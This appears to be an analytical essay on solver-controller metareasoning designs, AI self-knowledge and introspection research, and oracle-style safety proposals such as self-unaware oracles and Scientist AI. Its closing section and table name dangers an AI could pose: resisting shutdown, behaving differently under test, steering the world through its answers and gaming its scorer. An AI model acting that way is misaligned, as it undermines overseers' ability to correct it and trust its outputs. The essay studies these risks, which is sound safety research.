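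A defender of the relocation claim might reply that the controller doesn't need self-location. Perry had to work out which shopper was making the mess because there were several shoppers. This controller only ever deals with one solver, and its wiring ensures that the numbers apply to that solver. This is a reasonable way to use the term "self-model", but it would also give a self-model to a thermostat that stores how quickly its own heater warms the room, and the numbers would still contain no self-location.

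### Progress notes

A controller that writes notes and reads them later, like the one in Meta's Meta-Reasoning Agent, is a harder case. Most of its notes concern the task, but a note that an approach has failed is partly about the controller's own earlier decisions, and it guides the controller's later ones. Such a note therefore has the right subject and use for a self-model even if the controller is considered alone, so there is no need to settle whether the controller and solver are one system. Whether the notes count as a self-model then depends on whether the controller treats them as its own.

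This can be tested, at least for language models whose internal activations are available. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, a user's message or a system message, changing only its role. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the internal representations clearly separated the model's own message from the other two, a difference the paper calls a self-index. Seven of those 13 could also recognise their own messages when asked who had written them, but none of the other 12 could. If recognition were unrelated to the self-index, the chance that all seven models would have one would be about 0.004. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, claimed its own messages with probability 0.77 and messages from a user or the system with probability at most 0.07.

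They also ran a number-guessing game that closely resembles Perry's supermarket. After the rules are given, a message announces that its writer has chosen the number. The wording is the same whoever wrote it, but the model should invite the other player to guess if the message is its own, and make a guess if it is the user's. Li and colleagues then edited a few directions in the model's activations so that its own message was marked as a user's, or the reverse. Five of the seven combinations of model and reasoning mode that they edited could play the game well enough to test. In each of these five, at least one edit shifted the role the model took in the predicted direction, and no edit shifted it the other way.

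So recognition is sometimes a real feature of a language model that affects what it does, and its presence doesn't depend on how anyone draws a boundary. But the feature is narrow, because the models tracked the role that the conversation format assigned to a text, whether or not they had written it. A stranger's words would count as their own if the format assigned them the model's role. A model can also tell its own messages from a user's without knowing which model it is or whether someone is testing it.

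The experiment didn't involve progress notes, but it suggests that a controller's relation to its notes depends partly on how the surrounding code returns them. If the code returns the notes as the model's own earlier messages, a model with a self-index should mark them as its own. If the code pastes them into a user message, the same model should treat them as coming from outside. It could probably use most of them just as well, since accuracy on questions about a message's content was at least 93% in every role and under every edit. A note that an approach has failed is useful whoever wrote it, but the usefulness of a note like "I promised to check this lemma next" depends on who made the promise.

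## What the controller must know about itself

Giving a second module control of the solver's thinking raises the question of what controls that module. The controller's own deliberation also takes time and computation, so under rational metareasoning its benefit should justify using them. If judging this requires a model of the controller's own thinking, a designer who has kept the self-model out of the solver will need one in the controller.

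### The regress

*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the problem with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The simplest description of the decision lists the possible sums. But the saver could think before choosing, so a fuller description also lists ways of thinking about savings. The saver could also think about which of those ways to use, which adds a third set of options, and so on with no obvious end. People do stop at some finite level, as *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) points out, so the puzzle is why stopping there is rational.

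Trying to be optimal at every level would take a lot of computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) cites a proof by Lin and colleagues that, for a general class of problems, optimal metareasoning is computationally harder than optimal reasoning. With a good solver, perfect metareasoning is therefore likely to do worse than none, because it uses more computation to reach the same answer. A moderate amount of metareasoning can still do better than either. Sezener compares this to training a neural network, where many quick, rough adjustments often work better than a few carefully calculated ones.

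### Charging for the analysis

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied a system that plans how to solve a problem before it starts. They divide the total time into three parts:

t = t_e + t_m + t_mm

Here t_e is the time the solver spends executing the solution and t_m is the time the controller spends planning it. The third part, t_mm, is the time it takes to work out how long the other two should be.

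Suppose that after t_e seconds of execution the solver has achieved a fraction 1 − e^(−K·t_e) of the answer's full value, and that K is 0.10 without planning. It then needs 23.0 seconds to reach 90%. If each second of planning raises K by 0.05, the total time to reach 90% is shortest with about 4.8 seconds of planning and 6.8 of execution, or 11.6 altogether. If each second of planning raised K by less than about 0.004, the solver would reach 90% soonest by not planning at all.

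To find this split, the controller needs to know how fast the solver works and how much each second of planning speeds it up. Horvitz and Breese call the latter a metareasoning-efficiency constant. It depends partly on the controller itself, since a worse planner would speed the solver up less in the same time.

They stop the regress at t_mm, which they treat as a small constant because solving the equations takes little effort. In their simplest example, the controller only decides when to stop the solver. K is 0.10, each second of delay reduces the value by 0.04, and the calculation takes 0.01 seconds. The solver should run for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If each second of delay reduces the value by twice as much, the solver should run for only 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02.

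A constant t_mm doesn't change the best stopping time, because t_mm has already elapsed when the formula gives an answer. But it can change whether the formula is worth using. In the more urgent case, a calculation that took longer than about 0.27 seconds would cancel the whole gain, so the system would do better not to start it. Finding out which cases are like this would require another calculation, which would also take time. Horvitz and Breese avoid this problem by keeping the formula's calculation so short that skipping it would save almost no time.

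### Deciding how to decide

Some economists explain imperfect choices by assuming that people use the best decision procedure, given the time and effort that thinking takes. But if the best action is too hard to find, the best procedure may be too, and so may the best way to choose a procedure. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asked whether this regress makes the approach inconsistent.

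Suppose someone can take either $100 or a prize worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The rules determine which is better, but the person may not know which. They could guess, try a calculation, or buy a book of algorithms first. Each new option adds uncertainty, such as how long the calculation would take.

Lipman builds a sequence of sets of options. The first contains only the actions, the next adds procedures for reducing the uncertainty about them, and the one after that adds procedures for reducing the uncertainty about those procedures. He looks for a set that already contains every available way of reducing the uncertainty about its own members, so that the process adds nothing to it. In general, no finite level is such a set, and neither is the collection of all the finite levels. At each level the agent can investigate only the levels below, so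 a procedure that investigates one question about every finite level in turn doesn't belong to any of them. Lipman proves that the process stops if it continues far enough beyond the finite levels, provided that no single computation reveals too much.

The agent then takes whichever option looks best to it. In Lipman's account, only the person modelling the agent has to work through the sequence. We can therefore consistently describe a controller as choosing the best option it perceives, even if it acts on a quick and possibly mistaken view of its options. This answers the charge of inconsistency but doesn't provide a way to build a controller.

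Thorstad doubts that such a model describes agents with limited computation. Each further level takes much more computation to solve, and the benefits soon shrink. He also reports a discouraging result by Mongin (2000) that a solution exists only if the agent's deliberation leads to the same action whatever the evidence.

### Running a policy without reasoning about it

In practice, designers end the regress with a fixed policy at the top, which the controller runs automatically. The Lean controller evaluates its formula after a failure without first calculating whether the evaluation is worthwhile. In *MetaCtrl*, training fixed how the controller chooses among its four orders. The controller in Meta's Meta-Reasoning Agent reasons at length, but it goes through the same four stages in every cycle.

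The philosopher Jon Elster similarly proposed that people stop deliberating at some level and accept an option that is good enough. Thorstad objects that this assumes what it needs to show, because nothing guarantees that acting without further thought will turn out well enough. People could also deliberate about what counts as good enough.

The objection is weaker for a machine, because its designer can deliberate beforehand. Suppose half the cases in Horvitz and Breese's stopping example have the lower penalty for delay and half the higher one. The best single running time is 5.1 seconds, which gives an average net value of 0.094. Using the formula to choose a time for each case gives 0.127, so it is worth using if computing it takes less than about 0.57 seconds. The designer can make this comparison once, spreading the effort over every later run. Only the designer then needs information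 about how well the controller's policy works.

### Predicting its own next choice

A fixed policy can still involve self-prediction if it looks more than one step ahead, because the full value of a computation depends on what the controller does afterwards. That value is calculated by assuming the controller will choose well from then on.

Suppose that two steps of thinking cost 0.05 each and only the second brings a gain, of 0.20. The myopic value of the first step is −0.05, so a myopic controller stops. The two steps together are worth 0.20 − 0.10 = +0.10, but only to a controller that goes on to take the second. If it does so with probability q, the value of the first step is:

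−0.05 + q × (0.20 − 0.05) = −0.05 + 0.15q

This is positive only if q is above one third.

The second step has an immediate value of +0.15, so the myopic controller would take it if it got that far. The controller's true q is therefore 1. It stops at the beginning because it doesn't predict its own behaviour, even though that behaviour would have been right.

The controller can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose it assumes that it will continue, but interruptions stop it after the first step four times out of five. It expects to gain 0.10 but loses 0.02 on average. A controller that often fails to follow through needs to know this about itself, or at least have a policy that allows for it.

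The controller can make this prediction without an explicit self-model. The standard calculation works backwards from the choice after the first step, where continuing is worth 0.15 and stopping is worth nothing. It takes the larger value and subtracts 0.05 for the first step. Taking the larger value amounts to predicting that the controller will continue. This assumes only that the controller will still have the same goals and apply the same rule. A trained controller might instead have learned that first steps like this one tend to be worth taking, because in training it usually took the second step as well.

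A controller needs to know how much computation it has left, because it may run out even if it would always choose to continue. Sezener defines two versions of the value of a computation, one for an agent that can do no further computation and one for an agent that can do an unlimited amount. Most cases fall in between. A chess player might ignore a complicated move if there isn't time to think it through. In the two-step example, a controller with enough budget for only one step should take neither.

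### Counting its own calls

The Meta-Reasoning Agent keeps track of this with a simple rule, which Dahal and colleagues write as:

b(t+1) = b(t) − c(t) − w(t)

Here b(t) is the number of language-model calls remaining at the start of cycle t. During the cycle, the controller uses c(t) calls and the workers use w(t). If 20 calls remain and each cycle uses four controller calls and six worker calls, there are enough for two more cycles. If the rule counted only the worker calls, the controller would predict three.

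It is hard to think of a smaller representation of oneself than this. It registers that the controller's thinking uses calls, but not what the controller thinks about or how well. After the subtraction, b doesn't even distinguish the controller's calls from the workers'. The surrounding code does the counting and gives the controller the result. It also limits the damage from bad planning, since it forces the system to submit an available answer if the calls run out. (The code checks the budget only between cycles, so workers that are already running can take the total slightly over the limit.)

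To convert b into a number of remaining cycles, the controller must also predict c, which depends on its own behaviour. A rough estimate is easy, because four stages take at least four calls. But a stage can take several calls, for instance when the controller looks up earlier results, so a good estimate requires some knowledge of how often it makes extra calls.

### A model that includes the controller

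One result from control theory seems to imply that a controller needs much more self-knowledge. The internal model principle holds that, under certain assumptions, a controller that counteracts outside disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, prove a version in which the model covers the whole system, including the controller itself.

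For example, a street lamp's timer is a controller, the lamp is the thing it controls, and the cycle of day and night is the environment. The lamp should be on exactly when it is dark. Suppose a sensor in the lamp corrects the timer until it matches the daylight, after which the timer runs by itself. From then on, anyone who knows that the timer reads midnight can infer that it is dark and that the lamp is on. An hour later the timer, the lamp and the sky are still in step, so the inference still works.

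The theorem has three assumptions:

- The environment runs independently, and the controller receives information only from the thing it controls.
- From any starting point, the system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller stops reacting to the thing it controls.

The traditional version, in which the controller models only the environment, also requires each state of the environment to occur with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues consider this fourth assumption hard to motivate.

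The result implies much less self-knowledge than it seems to. A model here is a mapping from states of the whole system to states of the controller, and the mapping must remain correct as both change. The mapping in the proof takes the state of the whole system and keeps the controller's part, so it includes the controller only in the trivial sense that the controller's state equals itself. Baltieri and colleagues also stress that the mapping belongs to an outside description of the system and need not correspond to any mechanism inside it. An observer can use the mapping to attribute beliefs to the controller, but those beliefs never respond to observations.

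The third assumption also rules out most controllers of solvers. Baltieri and colleagues call it strong, because a controller that keeps a noisy system within some margin must keep reacting to it. The controller in *MetaCtrl* is useful only because it keeps reading the solver's reasoning. A fixed time limit would satisfy the third assumption, but it would satisfy the second only for an easy target, such as stopping on time.

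### What makes a controller need more

A controller needs to know more about itself when it can choose how it operates. Direct control makes each decision in a single call. On ProgramBench, the Meta-Reasoning Agent did worse than direct control with a small budget and better with a large one. Letting the controller choose between the four stages and a quick decision would be an obvious improvement. To choose well, it would have to predict how much its own deliberation would improve the next step, so it would need something like a performance profile of itself.

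The designer could avoid this by measuring the budget at which the two methods cross over and setting a threshold there. The controller would then need to know only how many calls remain. But the gap at the small budget was much wider with Opus 4.8 than with GPT-5.5, so the right threshold probably differs between models, and the designer would have to measure it again whenever the model changed.

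The controller must also know more about itself on long tasks, because a plan is useful only if the controller remembers it. Each stage of the Meta-Reasoning Agent starts with a fresh context, and the controller relies heavily on its own notes. On two of the benchmarks, Dahal and colleagues found that the controller read each note it retrieved an average of 4.4 to 9.8 times, compared with 1.9 to 3.3 times for the workers' results. A note to check a lemma next, for example, makes the controller more likely to take the second step of a plan after completing the first.

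None of this requires self-location, since the controller could use the count, the forecast and the performance profile without knowing which system it is. If several controllers shared a budget and each could read a table of everyone's calls, each would have to know which row was its own. The surrounding code could remove even that need by showing each controller only its own row.

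## What the solver still knows about itself

Adding a controller does not remove anything from the solver. *MetaCtrl*, for example, kept the solver's parameters frozen while training the controller, so the solver retained any self-knowledge it already had. The relocation claim requires a solver with no self-model, which adding a separate controller does not ensure.

A solver that is a language model can get knowledge about itself in at least four ways. It may learn facts about itself during training. Its activations may contain signals of its confidence. The controller may put information about the solver in the solver's prompt. The controller may also be the same model, in which case both modules have whatever knowledge is in the weights.

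### What training leaves behind

Language models learn from text that includes many people's accounts of their own thinking. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, warns that a model can draw on these accounts to produce a convincing description of its inner states, whether or not the description is true. Such descriptions are therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. A better test is whether the model can predict what it will do.

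*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour. When the models had only an abstract description and their general self-knowledge from training to go on, the average correlation was 0.04, hardly better than guessing. It rose to 0.19 when they could read a record of their past behaviour and to 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions.

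Fine-tuning a solver to behave in a certain way may also leave it able to describe that behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly chosen weights, then asked the models about those weights in a separate conversation. The fine-tuned models could report the weights. Common sense doesn't explain their success, since the original models' answers had almost no correlation with the weights (0.10 and −0.01). The fine-tuned models may have been monitoring their own decisions, or the fine-tuning may have stored a fact about their preferences that they later retrieved.

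### Signals of confidence

Ackerman presented the Delegate Game at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. A model and a simulated teammate first answer 50 questions each, and the model learns which of the teammate's answers were right. For each new question, the model either answers or passes the question to the teammate, aiming for as many right answers as possible between them. The model never has to state its confidence, but if it has a usable signal of that confidence, it should pass the teammate the questions it would probably get wrong.

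Ackerman estimated which questions those were from an earlier test, in which each model answered everything itself. He then calculated the correlation between answering a question correctly in that test and choosing to answer it in the game. Because hard questions often look hard, he controlled for surface cues such as a question's topic and length. Across 17 models and four sets of science and factual questions, the highest partial correlation was 0.3. When Ackerman replaced correctness with how evenly the model had spread its probabilities over the answer options, the best model's correlation was nearly 0.5.

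These effects are weak. A partial correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation left after removing the surface cues, and one of 0.5 for about 25%. Many models also relied on misleading cues. Several, for instance, passed on more of the numerical questions, although they were better than average at those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team ever scored higher than its better member would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

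Newer models generally showed stronger effects. The newest in the study came out in August 2025, so current models may well do better. The trend is unlikely to hold for every model, though, since five models in Cacioli's 2026 battery kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong.

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, examines whether a model can predict its own answer. Ackerman gives the model a question from the earlier test, tells it that its previous answer was wrong without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. A model that could work out its previous answer would never repeat it. Because any change to a prompt can alter an answer, Ackerman also measured how often each model changed its answer when told only that its response had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but the best achieved only about half the possible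 increase.

A model could also change its answers more often by guessing, choosing an implausible option or adding noise to its choice. Ackerman checked twelve models for these strategies, and only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of questions that none of the strategies could explain. All three are OpenAI models, so Ackerman suspects that the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text plays a part.

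Success at these games is evidence of a thin self-model. The confidence signal is about the model's own answers and guides what the model does with them, so it meets the conditions of subject and use. The games also require a limited form of recognition, because the model has to treat the confidence as its own and not its teammate's.

### Reading its own activations

A more direct approach is to ask a model about its activations. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) chose a direction in a model's activation space. They took sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour and labelled each one 0 or 1 according to where the model's activations fell along that direction. After reading a series of labelled examples, the model had to label a new sentence.

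Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It learned fastest when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences. Among the other directions, it did better on those that accounted for much of the variation in its activations. It still fell well short of the theoretical best, and Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report only a small part of what their activations contain.

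In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to study competing beliefs. If a prompt includes the claim that the capital of France is New York, both New York and Paris may be active inside the model. The researchers measured the strength of each belief by how often they could decode it from the activations. After seeing examples, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B often predicted these strengths well above chance.

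But these results don't show that the models have information nobody else could get. Anyone who read Ji-An and colleagues' labelled sentences could notice, without looking at any activations, that one label goes with moral behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to a related experiment, in which Ji-An and colleagues had models change their activations on request. The paper says that a model has strict privileged access to a quantity only if the model can use it and an observer with all the text can't reliably recover it.

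To meet this standard, Aoki and colleagues had four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they gave the model a score based on its activations, for example on how positive the activations were, without explaining how the score worked. Because the visible text was always the same, a model could deliberately raise its score only by using information from inside itself.

The models showed a statistically significant shift in the right direction in 45 of 120 settings, but every effect was small, and the positive results came mostly from one dataset and one model. I doubt even these results settle the matter, because the models received different scores depending on which direction the experimenters rewarded, and receiving higher numbers might itself make a model's activations more positive. So this is little evidence for strict privileged access. Aoki and colleagues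 add that a model could fail their test and still have such access.

### What the controller's orders reveal

A controller can also give the solver information about itself. Even the fixed sentences in *MetaCtrl* suggest to the solver that its reasoning has been repetitive or is already complete. The controller in *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) can convey much more, because it writes free-form instructions for the solver's next step. In one example, it tells the solver to make a substitution, simplify an expression and find its maximum. That instruction is entirely about the mathematics, but the same controller could tell a solver that it often makes sign errors.

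Meta's Meta-Reasoning Agent hides the controller's running account and deliberations from the workers. A worker starting afresh may receive no earlier results, but one repairing a proof may receive both the flawed proof and a critique of it. If another call to the same model wrote the proof, the worker has a sample of its own model's mistakes. Whether it identifies them as its own model's mistakes probably depends on how the surrounding code presents the text.

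A designer can limit what the solver learns about itself in this way by having the controller give orders about the task rather than about the solver. "Check whether the lemma holds when n is zero" is as useful for the next step as "you tend to forget the zero case", but it reveals much less about the solver.

### One model in both roles

Dahal and colleagues used the same model for the controller and its workers. Separate prompts can keep the controller's notes from the workers, but they can't separate knowledge in the shared weights.

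A designer could easily overlook this, as the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad proofs show. The controller's verdicts distinguished correct proofs from incorrect ones much better than the workers' confidence ratings did, although both came from the same weights. A designer who looked only at the ratings would think that the model could hardly find errors in its own proofs, but it evidently could when given the right instructions and material.

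Sharing weights also strengthens the case for treating the solver and controller as one system. Dahal and colleagues describe the controller's verdicts as the system judging its own answers. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* includes the view that "I" refers to the underlying model. On that view, anything the controller knows about its workers' typical mistakes is knowledge about itself.

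The Lean system avoids the problem because its controller is a statistical formula. Using two different language models should also help, though perhaps less if both were trained on similar text.

### Whether an outsider can know the solver as well

The system loses little by moving self-knowledge out of the solver if a controller can learn everything it needs from outside. Otherwise, the system still needs signals from the solver.

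Most experiments on this question follow a design by Binder and colleagues (2024). According to van Duijn and colleagues, Binder's group fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to make the same predictions from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model was more accurate, which suggests that it had information missing from the records.

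*Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that such a model could succeed by working out its answer internally and then reading off the property in question. This may not count as introspection in a strict sense, but for a designer it still gives the solver an advantage over an outsider. A controller could copy the method only by running the solver, which would use the computation that a prediction is supposed to save.

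Two studies by Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage. One compared models' explicit judgements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. The other study asked models to report their temperature, which controls how random their output is. According to Aoki and colleagues, models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature after writing a "factual" one, whatever the true setting. A different model could judge the temperature just as well from the same text.

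Song and colleagues offer another explanation for results like Binder's, which Lindsey discusses in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Models predict each other better when they are more alike, and every model is most like itself. After controlling for similarity, Song and colleagues found no further benefit from being the same model. Lindsey still attributes a model's advantage in predicting itself to its access to its own learned concepts, but agrees that this advantage doesn't demonstrate awareness of its own processing. The similarity explanation is awkward for the two-module design because it implies that the best outside predictor of a solver is a very similar model, which would also share much of the solver's knowledge.

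A controller most needs to predict whether the solver will be right. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Xiao and colleagues trained a single language model to predict the correctness of many other models' answers. It predicted their correctness as well as its own, and did better than models trained to predict only their own. Training on records from many solvers apparently helped more than being the solver in question.

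Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide privileged knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its activations at the end of the question, before it answered. They then tried to make the same prediction from a different model's activations on the same question. On the full test sets, the other model's activations usually worked just as well.

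However, models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions, pairs of similar-sized models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. Using an outside model's own correctness to predict the other model's would therefore be about 80% accurate. This method would always fail on questions that only one of the two models gets right, so Ashuach and colleagues tested their classifiers on those questions separately.

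There, a model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was small, about 5% of the gap between the best outside classifier and a perfect one. There was no advantage in mathematics, and on one set of school-level problems the outside models' activations were mostly better. A plausible reason is that mathematical difficulty depends largely on the problem, which outside models can also process, while recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored.

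The other 2026 results are mixed but mostly favour the outsiders. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated Binder's comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, training each to predict its own behaviour and the other's. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Claude Sonnet 4 read the same behavioural records as the tested models and predicted their behaviour better than they did, with an average correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19. Sonnet 4 may just be better at this kind of prediction, but a designer can choose a strong controller.

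*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite. A model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting its behavior in other cases than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer. Part of the advantage may come from reasoning text that only the model had seen, although the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such text, also had an advantage. But the other explanations all came from different model families, so similarity could account for this result too.

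A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable. A controller of a mathematical solver therefore probably loses very little by using an outside model with good records. If the solver has to recall facts, its own activations contain a little extra information.

But that extra information needn't stay with the solver. Ashuach and colleagues' classifiers read a model's activations from outside the model. A controller with such a classifier could use the solver's confidence signal to direct the thinking, even if the solver never used the signal itself.

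### When the self-model is duplicated

A signal in the activations isn't a self-model by itself, because the solver may never use it. But if the controller's model of the solver is rich enough, many current language models are likely to duplicate it when used as solvers, since Ackerman found usable confidence signals without special fine-tuning. When one model fills both roles, duplication is hard to avoid, because any self-knowledge the controller has from training is also in the solver's weights.

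The clearest exceptions would be a solver that doesn't act on its own confidence and a controller that has only a few statistics. Some existing models may already not act on their confidence when answering short questions. Deliberately training a solver to behave this way, and to keep doing so on long tasks, would require changing several stages of training.

Developers could filter the training text to remove descriptions of language models and of how these models are built and tested. The solver would then lack facts about its construction and most of what it would need to work out its own situation. It could probably still predict its performance about as well, because that ability seems to depend little on such descriptions.

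Confidence signals are harder to remove because they seem to be a by-product of doing the task. In Ashuach and colleagues' experiments, the extra signal for factual questions was absent from the models' early layers and grew from about a quarter of the way through the network, which is consistent with the models retrieving the fact from memory. A solver that can recall some facts but not others will probably always have different activations in the two cases. Training might teach it not to act on the difference, but doubt would then no longer prompt it to recheck a step, and the controller would have to find the doubtful steps itself.

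The later stages of training would also have to avoid rewarding the solver for stating its confidence, declining questions it can't answer or estimating how long it will need, as in *ROI-Reasoning*. Even rewarding only correct answers could be a problem, because a solver that checks its doubtful steps will tend to get more answers right.

The ability might also return after further fine-tuning. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models trained to report low-level signals in their own activations, and finds that they use components that also detect anomalies in those activations. A solver that had kept such components might need little training to use them for self-reports.

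The designer would still have to check that the solver lacked self-knowledge, which is harder than showing that it has some. Success at the Delegate Game is evidence of self-knowledge, but a model that has self-knowledge can still fail because it tends not to delegate or because the prompt doesn't bring out the ability.

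## Which dangers the separation reduces

Safety is the main reason to want a capable solver with no self-model, and Byrnes made the most direct case for one in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. An oracle, in this literature, is a system that only answers questions. Byrnes's oracle would learn by predicting missing parts of a vast body of data, such as the text of the internet. It is *self-unaware* if its model of the world doesn't single out the oracle, any of its parts or any of its effects.

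Under this definition, the oracle can still know a lot about itself in the third person. If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from news stories that an AI project uses that supercomputer. It would not conclude that the project is "me", because nothing in its model plays that role. Byrnes suggests showing the oracle a recording of its own calculations and asking how scientists might improve such a machine. Like Perry watching the shopper in the mirror, the oracle would be observing itself, but it would never discover this.

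People would ask this oracle for predictions instead of advice. To find a cancer treatment, a program would search the world model for the most probable scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years. People would then read the scenario and test the treatment themselves.

Byrnes thought that such a system could not set out to manipulate its readers or protect itself, because doing so takes two kinds of knowledge. The system must know what it is doing, for example that it has just written a 0 into a certain register. It must also know how its actions affect the world, for example that a programmer will read the register and act differently. One commenter proposed preventing the second kind of knowledge by keeping the system's own influence out of its data. Byrnes proposed preventing the first kind, so that the system could not begin to plan how to influence anyone.

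Byrnes noted, however, that once the oracle had become famous, its most probable scenario for curing Alzheimer's disease might be that scientists ask the oracle in Mexico. It would then have to predict its own answers using an imperfect outside view of itself, so he advised asking for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle.

### Whether anyone could build it

One commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but said that nobody knows how to build one. The commenter argued that a system predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world, so training for accurate prediction may by itself produce self-knowledge. Byrnes conceded that one of his main examples was wrong. He had imagined an unlimited computer searching for the program that best predicts the internet, but the program it found might have a self-model even if the search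 did not.

Rubi and Johannes (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, also think an oracle unaware of its own existence would be preferable, and explain why it is hard to get. Developers would need tools to find and remove a trained model's self-conception, or they would have to censor the training data so thoroughly that the model could never infer its existence. Even a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions" might be enough of a clue. A participant in the discussion of Byrnes's post described a similar difficulty at a former employer, which had scrubbed personal details from its customer data to the legal standard but could still narrow any customer's identity down to about three people.

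Byrnes's remark about attention raises a different problem, which is that rewards help determine which aspects of the world a learner models most accurately. He believed that the brain learns partly by prediction and partly from rewards, and hoped to leave the rewards out. His hand-built mechanism would then have to guide the learner's modeling instead, and he said he wasn't very confident about the idea.

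A hand-written controller with a few inputs, like the one in the Lean system, fits this description fairly well, but a controller that learns from rewards doesn't, because it reintroduces what Byrnes wanted to leave out. He also warned that his proposal wouldn't extend to agents, since an agent would immediately start to model itself and adjust its behaviour to that model. A controller that issues an instruction, reads the result and chooses the next one is closer to an agent than to his oracle.

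### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a more developed proposal. Its "Scientist AI" has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. It is meant to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. To keep its forecasts from influencing the events they describe, the system could make them about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. This is close to Byrnes's advice about the Alzheimer's question. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the safety bet "architectural", meaning that developers would direct growing capability into explanation and prediction, and so avoid the deception and power-seeking that people fear from agents.

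The later design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows the central component, the Predictor, to forecast the effects of its own published answers, but forbids any training signal that rewards it for those effects. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers may not choose between versions of it based on what happened after they released its answers. The paper calls this training *consequence-invariant*. The safety argument now depends only on the system having no stake in what its answers cause, and no longer on its being ignorant of itself.

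The Predictor is also paired with separate code, called the scaffold, somewhat like a solver with a controller. The scaffold is ordinary code that sends queries to the Predictor and decides whether to release the answers. Before releasing one, it obtains the Predictor's estimates of the probability of a specified harm with and without the release, and compares their log-odds. If the harm has a 1% chance when the answer is withheld and a 5% chance when it is released, the log-odds rise by about 1.65, from about −4.6 to about −2.9, so a scaffold with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch, with the Predictor estimating the consequences first.

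Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one Predictor in a million were dangerous and training could make them a hundred times as common, the chance would be at most one in ten thousand. The proof does not give values for R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such errors.

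The guarantee covers the Predictor's own possible misalignment, but not the safety of agents built around it or the effects of several Predictors interacting. In the terms used here, it applies mostly to the solver and would not cover a learned controller. The Predictor also has to be trained from scratch on specially labelled data, for which the paper sets requirements but gives no finished algorithm. The bound therefore gives little assurance to a designer who adds a controller to an existing language model.

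### Four dangers

The separation reduces some dangers more than others. The table shows what each danger requires and whether a solver and controller could still produce it together.

| Danger | Self-knowledge it needs | Module that holds it after the split | Can the two still produce it together? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-preservation | That a goal depends on a certain process continuing; the process need not appear as "me" | Mainly the controller, through its solver model | Yes, if the controller can affect running time, resources or shutdown |
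| Behaving differently under test | Self-location if deliberate; none if it is a learned response to cues | Any module that reads the prompt, often both | Yes, through cues alone |
| Steering the world through answers | That its answers have effects if deliberate; none if something else selects the answers | The solver if it models its readers; the controller if it learns from outcomes | Yes, if either selects answers by what follows from them |
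| Gaming the scorer | None | Neither needs any; the controller needs only experience of what scores well | Yes, easily |

In the discussion under his post, Byrnes distinguished three degrees of self-preservation: systems that protect themselves only by chance (his oracle), systems that do so by chance and then repeat what worked (bacteria), and systems that plan it from the start (humans and dangerous AIs). A commenter replied that selection can produce the second kind even if the system never notices what worked. If people shut down prediction projects less often when the predictions happen to favour the project's survival, the oldest surviving projects will tend to have that bias.

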